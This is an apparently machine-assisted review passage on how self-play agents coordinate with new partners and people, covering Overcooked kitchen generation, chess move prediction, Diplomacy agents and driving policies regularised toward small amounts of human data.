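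Training on varied maps discourages a convention only if it works badly on some of them. Both players see the same map each time, so any rule they can both apply to every map, such as "meet at the upper goal", still works. Other-play can break more conventions because it relabels the game differently for each player.

### Varied maps instead of varied partners

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested whether training on varied maps helps agents work with new partners. Let *S*(π, π′, *m*) be the average score when an agent with policy π plays with a partner with policy π′ on map *m*. Fictitious co-play keeps the map fixed and trains the agent to maximise

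average over partners π′ of *S*(π, π′, *m*).

Cross-Environment Cooperation keeps the partner fixed as a copy of the agent and changes the map instead:

average over maps *m* of *S*(π, π, *m*).

This requires only one agent, whereas fictitious co-play needs a new population of partners for every kitchen.

Jha and colleagues began with a small game called Dual Destination, in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid. The agents lose 1 point for each step but earn 3 points for every step they spend on opposite goal cells. On the original map, both goals are equally far from both agents, so they have to settle who goes up and who goes down. Ordinary self-play agents from different runs often failed to do this.

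The cross-environment agents trained with random starting points and goals and never saw the original map. When paired on that map with agents from other runs, they scored 0.931, where a perfectly responsive agent would score 0.955. Each step of delay loses 3 of the 200 points on which this scale is based, so the shortfall equals a delay of less than two steps in a 100-step game. Self-play and fictitious co-play agents both scored significantly lower, although they had trained on the original map.

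The agents from different runs may have learned the same convention, or they may just have reacted to each other's moves. On many random maps, one agent is clearly closer to one of the goals, which determines where each agent goes. On the original map, an agent that sees its partner heading for the upper goal can take the lower one, and it loses little by waiting.

The cross-environment agents did much worse when Jha and colleagues added a second pair of goals in another colour, so that partners also had to choose the same colour. On the original map, the agents' score with partners from other training runs fell to 0.404, compared with 0.251 for the population method and 0.083 for self-play. On new maps, it fell from 0.966 to 0.446. The score more than halved in both cases, though Jha and colleagues call the reduction slight. Some of the fall may have occurred because the new game is harder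 to learn, rather than because the agents made incompatible choices.

### A generator of kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that makes a new kitchen as follows:

1. Take the walls of one of the five original kitchens, and remove everything else.
2. Place a pot, an onion pile, a plate pile and a serving area where a cook can reach them, then add another of each on the remaining walls.
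3. Place the two cooks at random, putting one on each side if a divider splits the kitchen.
4. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half the time.
5. Start again if the objects are in the same places as in one of the test kitchens.

The program can make up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens, all solvable. The test kitchens were the five originals and 100 generated ones. The agents had not trained in any of these, but their training kitchens had the same five wall layouts.

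The main baselines were ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2023. E3T is a form of self-play that makes the partner act partly at random and trains an extra network to predict the partner's actions. The random moves lead the agent into situations that two competent copies would rarely reach. Jha and colleagues trained all three kinds of agent separately for each original kitchen, and gave every agent 3 billion steps of experience.

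When paired with agents from other runs, the cross-environment agents averaged 130.5, or about six and a half soups, across the five original kitchens. All three rivals scored lower, although only they had trained in those exact kitchens. In the 100 generated kitchens, agents trained with fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero every time. These agents had apparently learned sequences of moves suited to one kitchen instead of general cooking skills.

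Jha and colleagues also gave copies of the cross-environment agent another 100 million steps of self-play in a single original kitchen. This improved their scores with agents from other runs in that kitchen but made them worse in the generated kitchens.

Jha and colleagues also paired agents that had trained by different methods, to check that these scores didn't come from a habit shared by every run. The cross-environment agents did about as well with these unfamiliar partners as the population-trained agents did. In Counter Circuit, for instance, a self-play agent that had learned to go clockwise struggled to work with one that had learned to go counterclockwise, but a cross-environment agent could work with either.

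### The trial with 80 people

Half of the 80 participants played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. Each participant played a series of 200-step games, each with a different kind of agent, in random order, and rated every agent on seven questions.

| | Score with people | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| E3T | Highest | Below both cross-environment agents |
| Cross-environment agent | Below E3T, above fictitious co-play (*p* < .001) | Most adaptive, most consistent and least frustrating |
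| Cross-environment agent with extra training in the test kitchen | Below E3T, above fictitious co-play | Above E3T and fictitious co-play (both *p* < .01) |

E3T had trained in the test kitchen, but this can't fully explain its higher score, since the cross-environment agent with extra training had practised there too. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents followed people's plans even when the plans were inefficient, while E3T focused on the score. The cross-environment agent also had the fewest collisions with people and tended to get out of their way, which sometimes lost it points.

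The habit of giving way is the best evidence for the 2019 conjecture. It is useful in nearly any kitchen, and people do it too, so an agent could plausibly learn it from varied kitchens without playing with a person. However, the agents' fixed habits may have been no closer to people's than before. Agents with memory can also adapt to a partner's behaviour, and training failed when Jha and colleagues removed the memory. An agent that adapts could get good ratings without sharing any particular convention with its partner.

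The trial also had only English-speaking participants, and the agents were still improving when training stopped. Even so, it shows that self-play without any human data can produce a partner that people like. Earlier results with single kitchens had made this doubtful.

### Kitchens with different walls

In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) trained agents in kitchens whose walls were not copied from the test kitchens. They compared several ways of choosing the training kitchens, including methods that adjust the difficulty as the agent learns. In the most successful method, PAIRED, a separate network designs kitchens where one learner does well and another does badly, which keeps them hard but not impossible. The table shows average scores when each agent played with a copy of itself.

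| Source of the training kitchens | Five original kitchens | Mirrored, rotated and squeezed kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Replay of useful random kitchens (PLR) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Edits of earlier kitchens (ACCEL) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A designer network (PAIRED) | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The five original kitchens themselves | 216.8 | not reported |

Each soup is worth 20 points, and even the best of the first four methods averaged less than one soup per game. The agents had not learned to cook in unfamiliar kitchens. These scores are not evidence about conventions, because each agent played with a copy of itself, which shared its conventions.

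The agents' poor results were partly due to the training kitchens. About a quarter of the random ones were impossible to solve, and many others required long, inefficient sequences of actions. The agents also trained for only about 400 million steps, compared with 3 billion for the cross-environment agents. With better kitchens and longer training, they might have done much better.

But Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained the cross-environment agents and tested them in 32 altered kitchens, where they scored an average of 0.46, lower than agents trained in randomly generated kitchens. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and conclude that the cross-environment agents had learned strategies tied to the five original layouts. The count of 10¹⁷ kitchens is therefore a poor measure of variety, since all of them are rearrangements within five sets of walls.

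The agent trained with PAIRED also did poorly with unfamiliar partners. In Cramped Room, it scored 72 with experts trained by fictitious co-play. A player that moved at random scored 66 with the same experts, which evidently did most of the cooking, and an agent trained in the original kitchens scored 121.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues left MAESTRO out of their comparison because its way of choosing past opponents is hard to adapt to games with partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) nevertheless adapts this line of work to Overcooked. It presents a method for selecting training kitchens from 6,000 generated layouts and includes MAESTRO among the baselines.

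### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions?

When agents from different runs fail together, their conventions may not be the cause. Gessler and colleagues show this with a small example, the Button Game.

Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. There are twice as many numbered light bulbs as buttons, and each press turns on one bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is even for one animal and odd for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, scoring +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. He can always tell the animal from whether the number is odd or even, so he needs no agreement with Alice.

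Self-play agents still failed with partners from other runs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had seen only a few bulbs light up and hadn't learned how to respond to the others. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. The original failure was therefore entirely due to unfamiliar situations, though it looked like a clash of conventions.

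Gessler and colleagues argue that most failures between agents in the original Overcooked kitchens happen because agents reach situations they didn't meet in training, which would explain why starting from varied positions helped so much there. Training in varied kitchens also exposes an agent to many more situations, and this may account for most of the cross-environment agents' success. That would support the part of the 2019 conjecture about meeting more situations, but it wouldn't show that agents learn people's conventions.

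The two explanations come apart in OvercookedV2, a new version of the game that Gessler and colleagues designed. Each cook sees only the area nearby, the recipe changes at random, and only one cook can see it. Delivering the wrong soup costs points. The new kitchens come in three types:

- **Grounded coordination:** The informed cook can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook.
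- **Test-time protocol formation:** No such button exists, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code during the game.
- **Demo cook:** The cooks have neither a button nor feedback, but the ingredient that the informed cook puts in the pot is itself a clue to the recipe.

The table gives average scores in the simpler kitchen of each type.

| Training method and partner | Grounded coordination | Test-time protocol | Demo cook |
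|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with itself | 154 | 145 | 172 |
| Self-play, with other runs | −55 | −81 | 36 |
| Self-play from varied positions, with other runs | −17 | −55 | 112 |
| Other-play, with other runs | 4 | −3 | 47 |
| Fictitious co-play, with other runs | 46 | 6 | 1 |

Varied positions helped little in the first two kitchens, where each run relied on its own private signals. For example, leaving an ingredient on the middle counter avoids the penalty for pressing the button, but an agent can see this often and still not know what it means to an unfamiliar partner.

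Varied positions helped far more in the demo kitchen, where the action that conveys the recipe is also a step in cooking it. An onion in the pot suggests onion soup no matter who puts it there, whereas an ingredient on the middle counter could mean anything. Agents can learn what cooking steps mean by seeing more of the game, and people would probably understand them too.

These results come from varying positions within one kitchen rather than varying the kitchen itself. But in principle a code invented in self-play can work in every kitchen with a visible counter, so training on more kitchens would not obviously prevent agents from inventing one. Zhang and colleagues, who extended the cross-environment method, suggest testing their agents on this newer version of Overcooked in future work.

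### Ties that every map shares

Coordination Ring is the clearest example of a tie between two conventions that varying the kitchen doesn't settle. Two cooks never meet head-on if both go clockwise or both go counterclockwise. Rotating the kitchen doesn't change which way is clockwise. Mirroring it would reverse the natural direction for a particular arrangement of pots and onions, but two cooks who always went clockwise would still avoid each other.

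Zhang and colleagues examined eight agents that had trained separately across generated kitchens. In the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion and facing up, some agents tended to go up, which starts a clockwise trip, while others tended to go right, which starts a counterclockwise one. They found a similar split in Counter Circuit.

They also measured how much the agents' action probabilities differed overall. A score of 0 means that in any given situation, all the agents had the same action probabilities. For comparison, they measured the self-play agents used for fictitious co-play, each of which had trained in one kitchen.

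| Test kitchen | Trained across many kitchens | Trained in the test kitchen only |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.387 | 0.242 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 |
| Cramped Room | 0.222 | 0.261 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.308 | 0.281 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.309 |

The averages in the middle and right-hand columns are almost the same. If varied kitchens forced agents into one set of protocols, the middle column should be much lower. The measure also counts harmless differences, such as taking another route to the same pot, and some agents may have differed because they were in an unfamiliar kitchen, so it doesn't show how many of the differences would spoil a game. But it gives no sign that training runs in general converge on one way of playing.

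The remaining differences can lower scores substantially, even in a simpler game. In Zhang and colleagues' cooperative foraging task, two agents on a grid must reach the same one of two goals and stay there, and the goals move from map to map. Cross-environment agents coped well with new goal positions when they played with familiar partners. With new partners on new maps, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

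The foraging task is much like the lever game, except that the players can see each other move. Players in different runs might learn to meet at the upper goal, the left-hand goal or the goal nearest to one particular player. Each rule works on every map, and going to the slightly more distant goal takes only a few extra steps, so training may do little to discourage any of them.

When several solutions are equally good, people sometimes don't share a convention. In Carroll and colleagues' trial, people went both ways around Coordination Ring, so there was no single direction for an agent to learn. An agent does better to watch which way its partner is going and follow. *ConventionPlay* argues that even when one solution stands out, people don't always choose it, and may settle on a convention through personal context and past interactions. Maps contain neither of these, so training on generated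 maps can't teach an agent about them.

### Varying the partners as well

Since separate runs learn different conventions, their agents can serve as a varied set of training partners. Zhang and colleagues use them this way in Cross-Environment Co-Play, which has two stages. They first train several agents separately by self-play across generated kitchens, saving each one early, midway and late in training. They then freeze these partners and train a new agent to maximise

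average over maps *m* and partners π′ of *S*(π, π′, *m*).

The final population came from six training runs, and two further agents served as test partners.

Jha and colleagues had already tried varying both kitchens and partners by combining their method with E3T's partly random partners. In the five original kitchens, the combined agent scored 28.2 when paired with agents from other training runs, compared with 130.5 for the agent trained on varied kitchens alone. They suspected that the random partners made learning too noisy and that the agent needed a larger network and more training.

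Zhang and colleagues instead gave the agent an additional task of predicting the next state of the game from what it had seen and its own next action. Suppose the agent's partner is holding an onion and facing a pot. To predict how many onions the pot will contain, the agent has to know how pots work and guess what the partner will do. The training objective subtracts a penalty for wrong predictions from the agent's average score. Agents trained without this task scored clearly lower when paired with partners from other training runs.

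The agent could predict people's movements better than chance, although it had never trained with a person. It also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, one pot needed one onion and another needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot, which needed two, apparently because it expected the partner to bring the second onion. With a less skilled partner, it tended to fill the pot that needed only one, ensuring at least one soup.

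In the trial with 73 people described earlier, which used Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, this agent scored significantly higher than every other agent, including the cross-environment agent, trained with varied kitchens alone. People also rated it the least likely to get in their way. This agent and the cross-environment agent had not trained in the test kitchens, but the other four had.

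The result is strong evidence that varied partners add a benefit that varied kitchens don't provide. It doesn't show that combining the two is the best available method, because the trial left out E3T, which had scored higher than the cross-environment agents when paired with people in 2025. The kitchens also came from Jha and colleagues' generator, so the agents may still do badly in kitchens with different walls.

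Other methods target useful partners more directly. Kang and colleagues penalise agents for entering certain states, to steer partners towards different conventions. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2026) presents a method that needs no population. It generates partners during training and selects those from which the agent can currently learn the most, and it can also choose a kitchen at the same time. It performed strongly against other methods on several tests, including the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, where varied kitchens alone had worked poorly.

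## How well does self-play reproduce human behaviour, and how much human data does it need?

Self-play alone predicts human behaviour poorly. In a 2020 comparison, the best self-play chess engine matched 46% of human moves, while models trained on human games now match 57%. But self-play may need very little human data to settle on people's conventions. In simulated driving, an agent caused about two thirds fewer collisions with half an hour of human data. Reproducing people's mistakes and individual differences takes far more human data.

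### Predicting human moves in chess

In the standard test, a program predicts the move a player made in a position from a real game. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran this test on about 500,000 positions at each of nine skill levels, from a rating of 1100 to 1900 on a website where the average is about 1525. They left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

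The strongest version of Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that learns by self-play, matched up to 46% of human moves. Stockfish, which at that time relied on rules written by experts, matched 33–41%. These figures slightly overstate how well the engines reproduce human play, because some moves, such as recapturing a piece, are obvious to anyone.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that weakening a chess engine, as chess websites often do to give ordinary players a fair game, doesn't make it play more like a weaker person. One half-trained version of Leela matched about 40% of players' moves whether they were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, and the weakest version never matched more than 26%. A half-trained agent's many mistakes differ from the ones people make. The same is probably true of the half-trained partners in fictitious co-play, which may supply a useful range of skill without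 making human-like mistakes.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a similar network on human games instead of self-play. They made nine versions of this model, Maia, each trained on 12 million games by players in one rating band. Each version predicted moves most accurately for players in or near its own band, and the versions they reported in detail had peak accuracies of 50.8% to 52.9%. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders.

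*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3. *Matilda* (2026), a study of human-like chess play, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. The table gives results on a shared set of 884,049 positions.

| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
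| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |

No model could score 100% on this move-prediction test, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Maia-3's network design doesn't explain its human-like play, since Monroe and colleagues trained the same design on Leela's self-play games and it made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger.

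Predicting a particular player used to take far more data. According to *Matilda*, an early method improved predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 of the player's games, while a newer one works with about 20. The newer method starts from what a model has already learned about other players, so it only has to learn from the 20 games how this player differs from them.

A chess engine can beat people even if it predicts their moves badly, because chess is zero-sum. Prediction matters more in games where players need each other's cooperation. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that DORA, a Diplomacy agent trained by self-play alone, predicted just 29.1% of the orders people gave to their units. Self-play policies also predicted people's moves badly in Overcooked.

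### Driving without human data

Drivers also need to coordinate with each other. Which side of the road to use and who goes first at a junction are conventions, so we should expect self-play to get some of them wrong.

GIGAFLOW, a fast traffic simulator, seems to be a counterexample. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy over 1.6 billion km of self-play. The policy never saw human driving during training, but it had the best results to date on three driving benchmarks and outperformed earlier systems in recorded real-world scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

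In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) object that this result depended on nine individually tuned reward terms and on randomisation of the simulated world. On this view, the designers supplied the human norms by hand.

A reward term can encode a convention. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists the reward terms in its system, which is modelled on GIGAFLOW. The agents earn 0.25 for reaching each waypoint on their route and lose points for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. They also gain points for staying near the centre of the lane and facing its direction of travel. Driving against the lane loses them up to 0.025 every tenth of a second, so one second can cancel the reward for a waypoint. The map gives every lane a direction, so the agents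 never have to discover which side of the road people use.

Sisask and colleagues also tested their agents on a rule that the reward didn't cover. The agents trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where yield signs are much more common than stop signs. The map didn't distinguish the two, so Sisask and colleagues gave no penalty for failing to stop. They then tested the agents in CARLA, a simulator that requires a full stop at every stop sign, and watched recordings of 117 violations.

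| What happened at the stop sign | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| The agent had nobody to give way to | 62% |
| The agent stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The agent failed to stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

Self-play had mostly taught the agents to give way, which prevents collisions, but not to stop at an empty junction, which is useful only because the law requires it. The simulator represented each traffic light with a line that agents were not supposed to cross on red, but the line covered only their own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the agent went around the line through the oncoming lane.

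GIGAFLOW's policy made almost none of these mistakes. It scored 93 out of 100 on one CARLA benchmark, while Sisask and colleagues' two agents scored 29 and 30. But those agents' networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had trained on a different city's map, so their results don't refute GIGAFLOW's. The results also don't establish how GIGAFLOW's policy learned to stop, because Sisask and colleagues found the published account of its reward at stop lines contradictory.

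Writing norms into the reward is a legitimate way to use human knowledge, and researchers are still developing it. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without demonstrations, giving each type its own rewards and way of moving. But the designer has to think of every norm that matters. The alternative is to copy the norms from recordings of people.

### Regularised self-play

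In regularised self-play, the agent maximises its payoff minus a penalty for straying from an anchor policy, which is a policy copied from human data. Let τ(*a*) be the anchor's probability of taking action *a* in some situation, π(*a*) the agent's probability, and *Q*(*a*) the average payoff from that action, given how the other players behave. The agent chooses π to maximise

Σ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)).

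The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from τ, which is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. λ sets how heavily the agent is penalised for this divergence. The reference policy τ plays as people do, whereas in the regularised methods for zero-sum games it usually played every action equally often.

To find the best policy, define

π\*(*a*) = τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ) / *Z*,

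where *Z* is the sum of τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*Q*(*a*) = λ log(π\*(*a*)/τ(*a*)) + λ log *Z*.

If we put this into the objective, the τ terms cancel and leave

λ log *Z* − λ Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/π\*(*a*)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is λ times the divergence of π from π\*, which is smallest when π equals π\*. So the best policy is π\*, obtained by multiplying each of the anchor's probabilities by exp(payoff/λ) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

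Suppose people at a certain junction wait 80% and go 20% of the time, and that going earns 1 more than waiting. The anchor's odds of going are 0.25 to 1, and the agent multiplies them by exp(1/λ). If λ is 1, the odds become 0.68 to 1, and the agent goes 40% of the time.

In their work on driving, Cornelisse and colleagues reverse the divergence, so the penalty is Σ τ(*a*) log(τ(*a*)/π(*a*)). The solution is then π(*a*) = λτ(*a*)/(μ − *Q*(*a*)), where μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares the two penalties at the same junction.

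| λ | Agent goes, first version | Agent goes, reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 24% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 85% |

The two versions differ most when λ is small. The reversed penalty grows without limit as the agent stops doing something people do, so the agent still waits 15% of the time, compared with 3% under the first version. Jacob and colleagues, who used both versions in different games, did not find the exact form critical.

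The first version has a stricter limit at the other end, because if τ(*a*) is zero, π\*(*a*) is zero too, however good the action is. *TerraZero* (2026), which trains driving policies without demonstrations, objects more broadly that human anchors tie behaviour to the recorded data when self-play could explore beyond it.

Search that stays close to a model of human play can be both stronger and more human-like than the model alone, up to a point. Copying alone tends to produce weak players. The version of the chess model Maia trained on 1900-rated players seems to play hundreds of rating points below them, probably because people calculate ahead and Maia doesn't. Jacob and colleagues added a search that stays close to Maia, which raised the accuracy of predicting these players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. With suitable settings, the search also won more than 85% of its games against a model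 that only copied human play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had earlier found that search made Maia's predictions worse, but they used different settings.

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues used the first version of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, their agent predicted people's moves about as well as a clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it played better and predicted people's moves more accurately than the same search without the penalty.

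### How an anchor selects a convention

The anchor has a further effect in self-play, where the payoffs depend on a partner that is learning too. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and score 1 if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and 0 otherwise. If each keeps right with probability *p*, keeping right earns *p* on average and keeping left earns 1 − *p*. Let the anchor keep right 80% of the time, let λ be 0.2, and use the first version of the penalty. At each update, the odds of keeping right become

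4 × exp((2*p* − 1)/0.2).

If the agents start by keeping right 50% of the time, they move to 80%, then 98.8%, then 99.8%, and stay there. If they start at 10%, they end up keeping left about 96% of the time, despite the anchor. The threshold between the two outcomes is about 25%. It would be 50% if the anchor favoured neither side, so the anchor widens the range of starting points that lead to the human convention. A stronger penalty (λ = 0.5) removes the left-hand convention, and the agents end up keeping right 96% of the time wherever they start.

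Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, studied two-player games in which a player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely the partner follows it. They proved that starting training from a policy that agrees with some observed actions never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the observed convention, and that the right observation enlarges it.

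Lerer and Peysakhovich, who used neural networks, instead added a term to the self-play objective that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the observed actions. Apart from a constant, this term is the reversed penalty with the observed actions as the anchor. They tested the method in three games with artificial partners.

In one traffic game, ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals and lose 5 points for hitting each other. Over 20 runs, ordinary self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Observing 20 actions, two from each agent, was enough to steer a new agent to the convention of the group it would join. An agent trained only to imitate those 20 actions could not drive.

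In the second game, a speaker uses any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows 6,840 codes. Agents trained in separate runs could not communicate with each other. A small number of observations fixed this for both roles. Copying alone was enough for the speaker, who only has to attach a symbol to each landmark, but it failed badly for the listener, who also has to learn to move.

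The third game was a stag hunt, in which two players each get a reward of 5 for catching a stag together, or 1 for gathering a plant alone. Self-play did not learn to hunt in any run, because hunting brings no reward unless the partner hunts too. It often learned to hunt when it was also given a moderate number of observations of hunters. So human data can also lead self-play to a convention that it would almost never find on its own.

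### Diplodocus and Cicero

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, Diplodocus, to play seven-player Diplomacy and tested it against people. Diplodocus learns by self-play but is penalised for straying from a model trained to imitate human players.

When Diplodocus plans a move, it models each player with a λ drawn from a range between 0.0001 and 0.1, so some play much like the clone and others play mainly to win. It then usually picks its own move with λ at 0.0001, so it plays close to its best against opponents it models as fairly human.

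Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. With seven players, an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. The ranks below cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Player | Games | Average score | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
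| Diplodocus, stronger pull to the anchor | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus, weaker pull | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

Diplodocus's standard errors are about 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that it is better than the best people, or even better than the agent trained as a best response to a clone. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is too large to be due to chance. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

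Self-play that starts from human data can still drift away from human behaviour if training doesn't keep it close. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began as a clone of human play and then learned by ordinary self-play. It became worse at predicting people as training went on, and it scored 15% against a varied pool of programs, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

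Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. This requires human data, because self-play from scratch would almost certainly never arrive at English. Cicero combined a language model trained on players' messages with planning that stayed close to human play. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

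### Half an hour of human driving

Diplodocus and Cicero learned from large archives of games, and neither shows how little human data would have been enough. Cornelisse and colleagues measured this for driving. They call their method spiced self-play because a small amount of human data changes the result substantially.

They began with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second traffic scenes recorded by a self-driving car company. For the smallest useful anchor, they cloned the human driver of the recording car in 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, with the reversed penalty pulling it towards the clone. The reward was deliberately simple, with +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

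For the test, the policy drove one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if its car drove into a vehicle in front. The imitation model, SMART, learned from recorded driving without self-play.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
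| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days (full dataset) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play produced a policy that had a third as many collisions as self-play alone and fewer than half as many as imitation of the full dataset. The share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The policy also drove less aggressively, leaving larger gaps and giving way at junctions. Its trips took an average of 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for self-play alone.

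Ten minutes of data gave a much weaker result. At-fault collisions fell only to 1.4%, and collisions of all kinds rose to 3.9%, above the rate for self-play alone. The ten-minute clone was a poor guide because it predicted the driver's exact action only 23% of the time, compared with 36% for the 30-minute clone. The agent's slower driving may also have led more recorded cars to hit it from behind, because they never brake for it.

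The gain from 30 minutes of human data is also less clear if we count both collisions and driving off the road. The spiced policy left the road more than twice as often as the policy trained by self-play alone. The combined failure rate is 3.4% for the spiced policy and 3.3% for self-play alone, though drives that both collided and left the road may be counted twice. The spiced policy's rate falls to 2.8% with three hours of data and 2.5% with 30 hours.

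The 30 minutes covers only the driving that the clone copied. Self-play also used roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues cut these to ten scenes and kept the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate rose from 0.7% to 14%. Records of where cars start and finish are easier to collect than good demonstrations, but they are still data about human traffic.

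The test's biggest limitation is that the recorded road users can't react, whereas a real driver may brake when the agent pulls out or wave it through. The test therefore shows whether the agent can fit in with people who ignore it, but not whether it can work out with them who goes first. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against recorded traffic had an at-fault rate of 0.2–0.3% on this kind of test, lower than any spiced policy. But they collided more often when driving among copies of themselves.

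In the 200 scenes where paths crossed most often, and coordination therefore mattered most, the spiced policies had an at-fault rate of 2.1–2.8%. Self-play alone was still clearly worse, at 4.9%. But the spiced policies largely lost their advantage over imitation of the full dataset, which had a rate of 2.7%. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well these results would carry over to real roads.

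### When is a little data enough?

A little human data is enough when self-play can learn the skill by itself and needs people only to show which convention to use. Choosing between left and right takes one yes-or-no answer. Choosing among the 6,840 codes in the landmark game takes fewer than 13, and seeing the speaker name each landmark once would reveal the whole code. A clone must also learn everything else, including how to move, from the same observations, so 20 observations were enough for augmented self-play but useless for cloning. In Hanabi, a written description of the conventions served the same purpose without any recorded games.

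Adding a few recordings of human play to self-play works only if people follow one convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the agent's future partners are playing an equilibrium. People who go both ways around Coordination Ring don't fit that assumption, and a few recordings of them might push the agent towards whichever direction was more common in the sample.

Regularised self-play also tends to remove both the errors and the variety in its data. On the narrow road, the anchor kept left 20% of the time, but the trained agents did so only 0.2% of the time. This is an improvement if the 20% was noise in a small sample, but if one driver in five really does keep left, the agents have become a bad model of human drivers. A larger λ would preserve more of the variety, but also more of the clone's weaknesses.

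Spiced self-play, given 30 minutes of human data, raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725 on a benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. More data did not raise it further. Imitating the full dataset scored 0.755 but led to more collisions. The anchor was trained only on expert drivers in Waymo's own cars, so it held little information about how careless, nervous or inexperienced people drive. Maia, which does predict mistakes at each skill level, needed 12 million chess games per level.

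Small samples are also likely to miss rare situations. If a situation comes up at random, once an hour on average, 30 minutes of driving has a 61% chance of missing it, and three hours has a 5% chance. If a situation missing from the sample comes up in self-play, the clone's prediction of what a person would do may be wrong, because it has no examples to draw on, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards that prediction.

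## What follows for alignment methods that assume an optimal or human-like player?

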